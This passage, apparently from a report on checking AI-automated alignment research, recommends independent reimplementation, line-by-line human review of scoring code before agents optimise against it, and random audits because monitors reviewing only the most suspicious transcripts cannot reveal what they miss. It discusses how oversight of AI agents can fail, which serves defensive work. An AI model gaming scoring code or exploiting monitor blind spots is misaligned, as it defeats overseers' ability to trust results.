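Researchers should check for errors in shared libraries by using a second implementation that doesn't rely on the same library. This is too much work for every experiment but practical for the few results that others will build on. In the study of ten alignment failures, each method trained for about half an hour, so the 1,601 attempts took roughly 800 hours of processor time. Training the ten reported methods three times each with separate software would add about 15 hours, or 2%, plus the work of writing that software. The baseline should also be retrained with the separate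 software.

Human review is most valuable where one mistake can affect many results and where no test can settle the question. The scoring code meets the first condition, and people should read it line by line before agents start to optimise against it. The choice of objective meets both conditions. Someone has to decide whether a lower score on a deception benchmark would mean that the model is more honest, and whether the penalty in the formula protects what the developers care about. A model can list concerns about these choices, but Bowkis and colleagues give good reasons not to treat its approval as decisive.

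People should also check a random sample of the code that auditors have passed. If they review only the cases a monitor rates most suspicious, like the 50 transcripts a week at Anthropic, they can't learn what the monitor misses. If developers thoroughly test 300 randomly chosen components and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the passed components contain an error that such tests would detect. If they find an error, they can search the rest of the code for the same mistake and add a test for it.
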